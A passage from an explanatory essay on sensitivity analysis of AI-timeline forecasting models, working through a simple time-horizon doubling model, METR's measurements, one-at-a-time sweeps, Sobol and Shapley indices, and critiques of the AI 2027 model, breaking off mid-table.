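# Testing whether a forecasting model's conclusion depends on its inputs, and judging the charge that the answer was built in

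## How a forecasting model turns inputs into a date

A quantitative forecasting model is a calculation that starts from numbers about the present, applies assumptions about how those numbers change, and produces a date or a probability. Demographers use such models to forecast populations, and economists use them to forecast the costs of climate change. A small group of researchers uses them to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Their best-known models are the Biological Anchors report of 2020, which bases its forecast on computing power, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon overtakes human programmers.

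Critics of such forecasts tend to complain either that the answer depends on a number somebody guessed or, more harshly, that the forecaster started with the answer and built a calculation around it. Anyone with a copy of the model can partly check both complaints through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the model's inputs or form and seeing how the result changes. An input, or parameter, is a number that goes into the model, such as a growth rate or a starting value, whether someone measured it or judged it. The form, or structure, is the set of equations that connect the inputs to the result, and it includes the choice of what to leave out.

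### A model with one equation

Suppose that AI systems can complete tasks up to a certain length, and that this length keeps doubling at a steady pace. Then the wait until they reach some longer length is

time to target = number of doublings needed × doubling time

where the number of doublings is log₂(target length ÷ starting length).

A model might use a starting length of 15 minutes, a target of one working month (167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year) and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The target is 10,020 minutes, or 668 times the starting length. Nine doublings multiply the starting length by 512 and ten multiply it by 1,024, so reaching the target takes about 9.4 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take about 42 months. Counting from March 2025, the forecast date is September 2028.

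Of the three inputs, the doubling time affects the date most. The wait is proportional to it, so if the true doubling time is twice as long, the wait is 84 months instead of 42. The start and the target enter only through a logarithm, so getting the starting length wrong by a factor of two moves the date by just one doubling, four and a half months. A forecaster can therefore get a usable date from a rough estimate of the starting length, but needs an accurate doubling time.

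The form of the equation is easier to overlook than its inputs because it isn't a number. This equation keeps the doubling time constant, so the ninth doubling takes as long as the first. Under superexponential growth, where each doubling is faster than the last, the same three inputs would give an earlier date. The equation also leaves out money, chips, electricity and any help AI may give its developers. If chips ran short next year, the model could represent the shortage only with a fudged doubling time.

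### What METR's time horizon measures

The lengths in this model are time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own.

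METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks down to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizontal axis, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, is the logarithm of human time, so the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from one hour to two. One way to write the curve is

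p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon: put t equal to h and p comes out at one half. Setting p to 0.8 instead gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/k). It is always shorter, and often a good deal shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

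The base case's 15 minutes was the early 2025 figure for an 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, reported around 50 minutes at a 50% success rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting the small model from 50 minutes gives 7.6 doublings and 34 months, eight months less than the base case. People who agree about AI could still get these two results by choosing different success rates for the target.

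Both figures have since risen a long way and become harder to measure precisely. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates were imprecise because the suite had too few tasks that the newest models failed. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and from May 2026 it warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable.

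METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on The Information, the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the enlarged task suite are estimates.

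With those inputs, the small model gives a much shorter wait. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or seven and a half months. This comparison is a little unfair to the base case because METR's headline figures are for 50% success rather than 80%. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's was, it is about 7 hours, and the wait is 4.5 doublings, or 16 months. Starting from November 2026, that gives a date in early 2028, about half a year sooner than the base case.

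### Measured inputs and judged ones

The doubling time looks like the most solidly measured input to the model, but it depends on where the forecaster starts the trend. On METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, since the older suite gave 165 days for the period since 2023. The base case uses 4.5 months, which is close to the pace in 2025 alone. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports a doubling time of 135 days for that year, against 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. The choice between the recent and the long-run pace depends on whether the speed-up will last, which the data don't settle.

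Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The base case starts at 15 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat, so its first doubling was probably easier than the eight that follow.

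The target is a judgment. METR can measure whether an AI has reached a horizon of 167 hours, but somebody has to decide that a month-long horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to the event of interest, such as the automation of programming. METR warns against reading too much into its tasks, which are cleaner than most paid work because they come with full instructions and a score that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Correcting for a constant factor of 33 would add five doublings to the small model, or nearly two years. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, in which case a fixed correction would not be enough.

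An actuary can estimate the chance of dying at 60 from records of millions of deaths. There are no such records for machines taking over AI research, because it has never happened. To forecast an event without precedent, a forecaster has to choose something measurable that seems to lead towards it, judge how far along that scale the event lies, and judge whether the trend will continue that far. More data makes the measurements more precise but doesn't settle these judgements.

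Cotra's own forecast, for example, adjusted the small model's result by judgment. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent doublings looked faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours. The adjustment was in the right direction but too small. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

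The pseudonymous critic titotal, a physicist, argued, among other objections to the AI 2027 model, that a model needs a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before anyone uses it to make decisions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that people cannot avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is already relying on a guess about how soon AI will change the profession, even if they never write down a number. This seems right as a defence of using judged inputs in general, but it doesn't support any particular one. A guess can also look firmer inside an equation than it would on its own.

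### From one date to a distribution

Because the inputs are uncertain, serious forecasters rarely give a single date. They assign each uncertain input a distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is, and calculate the resulting distribution of dates. They usually do this with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from those distributions.

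In the small model, one might centre the doubling time on 4.5 months, with eight draws in ten falling between 3 and 6.75 months, and the target on 167 hours, with eight draws in ten falling within a factor of four of that. Both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The first run might draw a doubling time of 3.8 months and a target of 300 hours. Reaching that target takes 10.2 doublings, or 39 months. The next might draw 6.1 months and 100 hours, which takes 8.6 doublings, or 53 months. After ten thousand runs, the computer sorts the answers. The median is about 42 months, and eight in ten answers lie between roughly 26 and 66 months after March 2025, which is from the middle of 2027 to the autumn of 2030.

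The simulation only carries the widths of the input distributions through the equation, and in this example the widths are made up. Readers can easily mistake a chart of those ten thousand runs for evidence. Every run also uses the same form of equation. If doublings in fact speed up or stall, all ten thousand runs contain the same error, and the range from 26 to 66 months does not reflect it.

### Two opposite faults

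Changing the inputs can show that a result depends heavily on a number nobody knows well. The small model has this fault. Its base case is 42 months, which gives September 2028. Using METR's doubling time since 2024 shortens that to 27 months, or mid-2027, while using METR's doubling time since 2019 lengthens it to 60 months, or early 2030. A reader who hears only "September 2028" has learned mainly which doubling time the forecaster picked. Critics of the Biological Anchors report have made much the same complaint about one of its inputs.

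A model can also fail the other way, by giving a result that barely changes with an input that should matter. Suppose the best AI of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones. The small model would then need 15.3 doublings and take 69 months, over two years longer. A forecast that extends a trend should give a later date when AI starts much further behind. If a similar model gives nearly the same date for 15 seconds as for 15 minutes, its date cannot be coming from the measured abilities of AI. It must be coming from other inputs or from the equations, which raises the suspicion that somebody put it there. Critics made this charge against the AI 2027 model.

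How much a result should change with an input depends on what the input represents, so a steady result isn't necessarily good, and a large change may be correct. In the small model, halving the starting horizon should add one doubling, which takes four and a half months. That shift is correct, even though it is only about a tenth of the total time and might look like insensitivity to someone who expected the time to double.

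A conclusion is robust if it survives every change of input and form that the evidence leaves open. In practice, people test only some of those changes and call whatever survives robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which moves the date in the small model by about five months. The doubling time is therefore robust to the treatment of the human times but not to the choice of starting year, which ErnestScribbler was not testing.

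Robustness does not guarantee that a forecast is correct, either. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and could change the doubling time. Rerunning the model on the same data will not remove an error that runs through all of it. Similarly, if benchmark tasks are a poor guide to real work, as Naam complains, every version of a forecast built on them can agree on a date and still be wrong.

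A result that is sensitive to its inputs can still be correct. The small model's 42 months depends heavily on a doubling time of 4.5 months. If that turns out to be the actual pace, the date will be about right, even though the other runs gave widely varying dates. In 2025, that variation was a reason to be less confident in the date, but it wasn't evidence for a different one.

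## Varying the inputs, one at a time and all together

Readers of a forecast need to know which input matters most and how far it can move before the conclusion fails. To find out, an analyst writes down the conclusion to test, lists the inputs, and gives each one a range. The analyst then varies the inputs one at a time across their ranges, ranks them by their effect, and finally varies them all together. Many published analyses leave out the last step.

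### Choosing the claim, the inputs and the ranges

"September 2028" is a poor conclusion to test because almost any change of input moves it a little. A better choice is a claim that is either true or false in each run, such as "AI reaches a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027". In the small doubling model, that means reaching it within 33 months of March 2025. The choice of claim matters because the same model, with the same inputs, can support some claims much better than others. In this model, "before 2035" is a far safer claim than "before 2028".

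The list of inputs should include those that nobody thinks of as uncertain. The small model has three obvious inputs: the doubling time, the starting length and the target. It also contains an 80% success rate, a working year of 2,000 hours and, less visibly, a zero chance that progress stalls. Some inputs are rules rather than numbers. *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), a study of agent-based models (simulations of many interacting individuals), found that the most important driver of one model's results was not a numerical parameter, so testing only the parameters would have missed it. An analyst can number the alternative rules and treat the choice among them as one more input. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) recommends treating scenarios the same way, by running one analysis with the scenario as an input instead of a separate analysis for each.

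The analyst should next choose a range for each input that covers the values informed people could defend, and should do so before seeing how the range affects the answer. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) applied various methods to three simulators and found that the methods mostly ranked the inputs alike, but that the choice of ranges was "particularly critical". An analyst who has one day should probably spend most of it on the ranges.

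METR's data give a doubling time of 2.9 to 6.4 months, depending on the starting year. Future doubling times could fall outside that range, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives one reason. If better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computing power, then the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then lengthen a doubling time of 4.5 months to 9. The argument assumes that AI doesn't start improving algorithms fast enough to make up for the slowdown, a contestable assumption, as the paper acknowledges. A range of 2.5 to 9 months allows for this slowdown and for a modest speed-up.

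Disagreement among forecasters can help set a range, but that range may be too narrow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains a forecast of the same form as the small model, but the quantity that doubles is a measure of how much AI speeds up its developers' work. Recent data suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months. One of the forecasters used 5 months instead, partly in deference to two respected researchers who thought it was longer. That choice alone makes the wait nearly 40% longer. A range of 3.6 to 5 months would cover the views of a few people who talk to each other, but it might not cover all the values consistent with the evidence.

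### Sweeping one input

A sweep is a series of runs in which one input moves through its range while the others stay fixed. With 9.4 doublings to go, a sweep of the doubling time gives these results:

| Doubling time (months) | Wait (months) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 23 | February 2027 |
| 3.5 | 33 | December 2027 |
| 4.5 | 42 | September 2028 |
| 6 | 56 | November 2029 |
| 9 | 84 | March 2032 |

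The table also contains the tipping value, the value of the input at which the claim changes from true to false. A tipping value is often more useful than the sweep it comes from, because people can compare it directly with the evidence. For arrival within 33 months, the doubling time must be no more than 33 ÷ 9.4, or about 3.5 months (107 days). METR's trend since 2024, at 89 days, is fast enough to make the claim true, but its trend since 2023, at 131 days, is too slow. The claim that AI reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 therefore wasn't robust on those figures, since a defensible choice of starting year could reverse it.

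After sweeping every input, analysts usually draw a tornado chart. A vertical line marks the base case, here 42 months, and each input gets a horizontal bar from the lowest result in its sweep to the highest. The bars are stacked with the longest on top, which gives the chart a funnel shape. In the small model, the doubling time has the longest bar, from 23 to 84 months. The target is next, with a bar from 33 to 51 months if it could be anywhere from a quarter of 167 hours to four times that. The starting length, varied by a factor of two either way, has a short bar from 38 to 47 months.

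A bar's length depends on the width of the input's range as well as on the model, so a forecaster can shorten any bar by being more confident about the input and narrowing its range. Tornado charts also use only two values per input, so they can't show whether the result changes steadily between them, as Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*. A spider chart, which plots a line through several values of each input, does show this, but it moves every input by the same percentages. In the small model, a 50% shift would be a serious change to the doubling time but a trivial one to the target.

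### What sweeps miss

The tipping value of 3.5 months holds only for 9.4 doublings. If AI needs 7 doublings, a doubling time of 4.7 months is fast enough, and if it needs 16, the doubling time has to be about 2 months. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as it does in any model that multiplies them.

Moving all three inputs to their slow ends gives a wait of 12.4 doublings of 9 months each, or 111 months. No sweep gave a wait longer than 84 months, and adding the three separate delays to the base case gives only 98. At the fast ends, the wait is 16 months, while the shortest wait in any sweep was 23. In the slowest combination, AI reaches the target in mid-2034, so the conclusion "before 2035" holds for every combination of inputs within these ranges.

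Sweeps can also miss an input's effect altogether. Suppose the model included a chip shortage that starts in January 2029 and halts progress for up to two years. In the base case, AI reaches the target in September 2028, before the shortage begins, so varying the shortage's length doesn't change the date. The tornado chart would show no bar for the shortage, and an analyst might drop it from the model. But with a doubling time of 6 months, AI would still be short of the target when the shortage began, and the halt would delay the date by its full length.

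Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument for how much of the possible ground sweeps leave unvisited. Rescale every input so that its range runs from 0 to 1. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube, and the base case sits at the centre. Moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. Every point that the sweeps visit therefore lies inside the ball that just fits in the cube, and this ball fills 52% of it. For k inputs the fraction is

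π^(k/2) ÷ (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ(k/2 + 1) is the factorial of k/2 when k is even. With ten inputs, it comes to π⁵ ÷ (1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%. Sweeps leave at least 99.75% of the ten-dimensional cube unexplored. The figure is generous to the sweeps, as *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on battery simulation, remarks, because they cover only a cross of thin lines inside the ball.

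Taken literally, the argument would also count against random sampling, since any finite set of points has zero volume, and even ten thousand random draws in ten dimensions leave most of the cube far from the nearest point. A better objection to sweeps is that they miss the typical case. If ten inputs vary independently along bell curves, a random draw lies about three standard deviations from the centre, because most inputs are off their central values at once. A sweep that takes one input to the end of its 80% range gets only 1.3 standard deviations away, so nearly all the situations the forecaster considers possible are unlike any of the runs.

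Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect everywhere and the effects add up. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) accept this in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, but they could classify only about 7% of the papers they reviewed as using a linear model. The small doubling model isn't linear, but the logarithm of the wait is the sum of two logarithms, so anyone who works in logs can safely add up the separate effects. There is no similar way to add up the effects in a model with thirty inputs and several switches.

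An intermediate option is to vary the inputs two at a time and show the results for each pair as a coloured grid. However, ten inputs make 45 pairs, and this method doesn't test the effect of changing three or more inputs together.

### Screening with a few dozen runs

Methods that vary all the inputs over their whole ranges go by the name of global sensitivity analysis. The cheapest in common use is Morris screening, after the statistician Max Morris. The computer picks a random starting point, moves one input by a fixed step, then moves another from the new position, and continues until it has moved every input once. It then repeats the whole path from other random starting points. Each move gives one elementary effect:

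effect of input i = (result after the move − result before it) ÷ size of the step

One path through p inputs takes p + 1 runs, so r paths take r(p + 1). The analyst looks at the average and the spread of each input's effects. A large average means the input matters. A large spread means its effect depends on the values of the other inputs or the response is curved, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. If an input's effects are all zero, the analyst can probably leave it out.

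In the small model, lengthening the doubling time by one month adds one month to the wait for each remaining doubling, so the elementary effect is 7 months when AI needs 7 doublings and 16 months when it needs 16. This difference shows that the two inputs interact, which the tornado chart didn't show.

Morris screening needs few runs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tried it at Los Alamos National Laboratory on a model of the strength of materials with ten uncertain inputs. Four paths, or 44 runs, were enough to identify the three inputs that also ranked highest in a much larger analysis. But the screening does not show what share of the uncertainty each input accounts for.

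### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do give shares. They start from the variance of the result when every input varies at once, and divide it among the inputs and their interactions. Writing y for the result, V for variance and E for average, the first-order index of input i is

S_i = V[E(y | x_i)] ÷ V(y)

To calculate S_i, an analyst fixes x_i at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of x_i. S_i is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. It is the share of the variance that one could expect to remove by learning the true value of x_i, so it is a guide to which input most deserves further research.

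The total index reverses the procedure:

T_i = E[V(y | all inputs except x_i)] ÷ V(y)

T_i is the share of the variance expected to remain once every input except x_i is known. It includes x_i's own effect and every interaction involving x_i. If T_i is close to zero, an analyst can fix x_i at any value in its range with little effect on the output. If T_i is well above S_i, x_i affects the output largely through interactions, as the chip shortage does. The total indices can add up to more than 100%, because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both.

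*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to estimate the indices. The computer fills two tables, A and B, with N random rows each and one column per input. For each input, it then copies A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. Each row of A differs from the same row of the copy in only that input, so any difference between their results comes from that input. One of the most accurate estimates of T_i is half the average squared difference between these results, divided by the total variance. With k inputs there are k + 2 tables, so the procedure takes N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for ten inputs and a thousand rows.

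A laptop can run the small model 12,000 times in well under a second. For a simulator that takes an hour per run, analysts often build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs, and calculate the indices from that. In the materials model, an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave nearly the same indices as two million runs of the model itself. One input accounted for about 70% of the variance by itself, and the next two for about 10% and 5%. The interaction between the top two added 6%, and two of the ten inputs accounted for none of the variance.

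The small model is simple enough to do by hand. Let the doubling time have an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, and let the number of doublings, which combines the doubts about the start and the target, have an illustrative 80% range of 7 to 16. Both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and they are independent. Since

ln(wait) = ln(doubling time) + ln(number of doublings)

the two variances add up to the variance of the log of the wait. An 80% range spans 2.56 standard deviations. For the doubling time, ln(9 ÷ 2.5) is 1.28, which gives a standard deviation of 0.50 and a variance of 0.250. For the number of doublings, ln(16 ÷ 7) is 0.83, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the variance is 0.104. The total is 0.354, of which the doubling time accounts for about 71% and the number of doublings for about 29%. In logs there is no interaction, so the first-order and total indices are equal.

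These shares are easy to misread as the amount by which the forecast would narrow if an input were known exactly. The median wait is now 50 months, because both ranges centre on slightly higher values than the base case, and the 80% range runs from 23 to 108 months. If someone established that the doubling time was exactly 4.7 months, the middle of its range, the forecast would run from 33 to 76 months, which is much narrower but still three and a half years wide. Variance is a squared quantity, so removing 71% of it reduces the standard deviation by only 46%.

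The shares also depend on the scale. When the variance is calculated in months rather than in logs, the doubling time accounts for 67% of it, the number of doublings for 26%, and their interaction for the other 7%. Neither set of figures is more correct, but an analyst has to report which scale produced them.

### How a joint analysis can mislead

The most damaging errors are made in choosing the input ranges, before anything is computed. Suppose that the forecaster above is sure of the recent trend and gives the doubling time an 80% range of 4 to 5.5 months. Its share of the variance drops from 71% to 13%, and the number of doublings becomes by far the more important input. The forecast narrows to between 32 and 77 months, although only the forecaster's assumed range has changed. Someone reading the indices would conclude that the doubling time hardly matters, when the forecaster has merely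 assumed that it is well known.

Saltelli and Aleksankina's group warn that carrying all the uncertainty through a model may give an inconveniently wide range of results, and that modellers may then "massage" the input ranges until the output looks better. A reader checking a sensitivity analysis should therefore look first at the input ranges and ask where each one came from.

Fixing an input at one value is the extreme case of a narrow range. The input then gets a share of exactly zero, so the table of indices cannot distinguish it from an input that makes no difference. If the number of doublings were fixed, the doubling time would get 100%. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) held the starting time horizon constant, so varying the model's other inputs could not show how much the starting horizon mattered.

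METR's forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon shows that a careful analysis of the inputs can still leave out most of the uncertainty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR changed its data at random 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise, including the limited number of tasks, the luck of individual runs and errors in the human times, and recorded how far each source moved the date. The resulting 80% interval for a 50% success rate ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. METR noted beside the chart that the interval left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these accounted for most of the uncertainty. The trend has since changed, and if the doubling time of about 3.6 months reported in November 2026 continues, AI will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, a year before the interval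 begins. METR had allowed for roughly this outcome in a separate calculation, which used only the trend of 2024 and 2025 and gave a date as early as the beginning of 2027.

Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem, because the usual Sobol calculation assumes that each input varies independently. Someone who thinks METR's tasks overstate AI's abilities has reason to require a longer horizon, and so more doublings, and also to expect slower progress on real work, so for that person the two inputs rise and fall together. The researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, which is based on computing power, also has linked inputs.

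If the logs of the two inputs in the worked case have a correlation of 0.5, the forecast widens from 23–108 months to 20–126, because a longer doubling time now tends to come with more doublings. The first-order indices become 85% for the doubling time and 64% for the number of doublings, and the total indices become 36% and 15%. The first-order indices add up to 149% and the total indices to 51%, so neither set can be used to divide the uncertainty between the inputs.

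Shapley effects fix this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and records how much more of the variance each input explains when it is learned. An input's Shapley effect is the average of these amounts over all the orders. In the example, the doubling time explains 85% of the variance if it comes first and adds 36% if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 61%. The number of doublings gets the other 39%. Owen (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argues for this measure because, unlike some rival methods for correlated inputs, it never gives an input negative importance.

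This fair division can give a share of the output variance to an input the model doesn't use. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) consider a model that returns one input and ignores a second, correlated input. If the correlation is ρ, the unused input still gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, which is 32% when ρ is 0.8. This is reasonable for deciding what to measure, because measuring the unused input would give us information about the used one. But it doesn't show whether the model responds to an input. The total index is a better guide to that, and it is zero for the unused input.

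Dividing the variance among the inputs can be the wrong approach, because many forecasting models include runs in which the event never happens, and a wait of "never" has no finite variance. Programmers get round this by entering a distant date, but the ranking of the inputs then depends on the date they choose. Suppose one run in ten stalls for good, and the other nine behave as in the worked case with independent inputs. If the program records a stall as arrival in March 2050, the chance of a stall accounts for about 80% of the variance in months. If it uses March 2100, the figure is 98%. Dropping the stalled runs is no better, since it removes the possibility of a stall from the analysis.

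Going back to a true-or-false claim avoids the difficulty, because a run that never reaches the target counts as false. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend Monte Carlo filtering for such cases. The analyst sorts the runs by whether they make the claim true, then compares the inputs in the two groups, usually with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the worked case without stalls, about 24% of runs reach the target by the end of 2027. The geometric mean of their doubling times is 2.8 months, compared with 5.6 in the other runs. The number of doublings differs less, at 8.4 compared with 11.4. These differences show what would have to be true for the early date to come about.

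The delta index, another alternative, measures how much the whole distribution of results shifts, on average, when one input is fixed. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 1. Unlike a Sobol index, it is the same whether results are expressed in months or in logs. Francom and Nachtsheim found that the third most important input by variance in the materials model ranked second by delta. The drawback is that a delta of 0.3 is harder to interpret than a Sobol index of 0.3, which means 30% of the variance.

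### What reviewers found in published work

Official advice has favoured joint methods for years. Tarantola (2010) quotes European guidelines from January 2009 under which a sensitivity analysis can explore how key parameters interact, as well as what each one does. Practice has changed more slowly. Saltelli and Aleksankina's group took the twenty most-cited recent papers on sensitivity analysis of models in each of 19 fields and discarded those that varied a single input or contained no relevant analysis, which left 280. Of these, 41% used global methods and 34% moved one input at a time. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or described it too vaguely to classify. The abstract of the published version of *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* reports that 42% of papers failed to explore the inputs properly. Ordinary papers are probably worse, since the sample was drawn from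 highly cited ones.

In a 2016 talk, Saltelli had reported a much lower count: only 4 in 100 papers with a sensitivity analysis used a global method. That count relied on a keyword search. According to the later review, it was too low because some authors use simple global methods, such as scatterplots of a Monte Carlo run, without naming a technique that the search would catch.

In medicine, and in economics and finance, the reviewers often found studies that paired a Monte Carlo simulation of the total uncertainty with one-at-a-time sweeps. Those modellers already had thousands of runs with every input varying, and could have used them to rank the inputs by influence with almost no extra work. A Monte Carlo simulation alone is not a global sensitivity analysis, because a histogram of dates does not show which inputs produced the spread.

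The review gives several reasons why sweeps are popular. They are easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the one input that moved. Modellers also trust their base case and prefer to stay near it. Moving many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model, though the reviewers consider this an advantage of global methods because a crash usually exposes a bug.

Kozlova and Yeomans found worse practice in their newer review, which covers real options, a branch of investment analysis that values the ability to delay or change a project. They searched for papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords and could assess 131 of them. Two-thirds varied one input at a time, 22% varied two, and only four papers used a global method. Most tested between two and five inputs, and just 6% tested more than ten. Most papers on real options don't mention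 sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords at all, which is odd for a field that exists because ordinary investment appraisal ignores uncertainty.

No comparable count exists for AI forecasts, which are too few and too varied for one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that the influential models lack independent validation. They called for outsiders to attack the core assumptions and run transparent sensitivity analyses, with scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling and macroeconomics. On sensitivity analysis, at least, forecasters should aim higher than those fields. The Saltelli review found more papers using one-at-a-time methods than global ones in both earth and planetary sciences (13 to 11) and economics and finance (8 to 5).

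## Changing the form of the model and running it into the past

Sweeps, Monte Carlo runs and Sobol analyses vary a model's inputs but keep its equations fixed. An error in the equations affects every run, so these methods don't reveal it.

An analyst can sometimes turn an assumption about the model's form into an input. If each doubling in the small model took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 28 months rather than the base case's 42, which moves the date from September 2028 to July 2027. If each took 10% longer, it would take 65 months, until August 2030. But varying this percentage covers only steady speed-ups and slowdowns. Modeling progress that levels off at a ceiling, or that has to wait for new chip factories, requires different equations.

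Changing a model's form can matter more than adding new data. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the *AI Futures Model*, which moved the median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. Most of the shift came from better representing how AI speeds up AI research. The group says these modelling changes altered its views more than new evidence since April did.

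The two main ways to test a model's form are to rebuild it with alternative equations and compare the results, and to run it into the past (a backcast) and compare its output with what happened.

### Two curves through eleven points

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who criticised the AI 2027 model, fitted two curves to the 11 time horizons that METR had published. Both curves have three adjustable parameters, and both put the 80% time horizon at 9.5 minutes in spring 2025. One has the same form as AI 2027's superexponential curve. Its doubling time starts at 4.6 months, and each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. In the other, which titotal called "quadexp", the number of doublings completed after t years is

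2.17t + 0.1t²

so that progress speeds up gently. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, however, the superexponential curve has reached an infinite time horizon, while quadexp has reached a horizon of a few months.

The two curves stay close for a while after the data end. After one year they predict horizons of 66 and 46 minutes, a smaller difference than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates. After two years they predict about 14.5 hours and a little over 4 hours, which METR could probably tell apart. A forecaster in 2025 therefore had to choose between them on other grounds. titotal thought that METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an ordinary exponential to so few points, and that AI 2027's full equation, with six or more parameters, was far too complicated.

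In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had more free variables than anyone would want for fitting 11 points. But he replied that its authors had set many of the values by judgment and from other evidence rather than by fitting them to the points. This is a fair answer to the charge of overfitting, but it also means that the METR data give the chosen form very little support.

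### Six curves, from 2026 to never

titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument that somebody might make for it, and read off when each one would reach the horizon needed for a superhuman coder. Two of AI 2027's authors had set that threshold very differently. Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland at 10 years.

| Curve | Assumption | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
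| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, starting from the pace of 2024–25, and the earliest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
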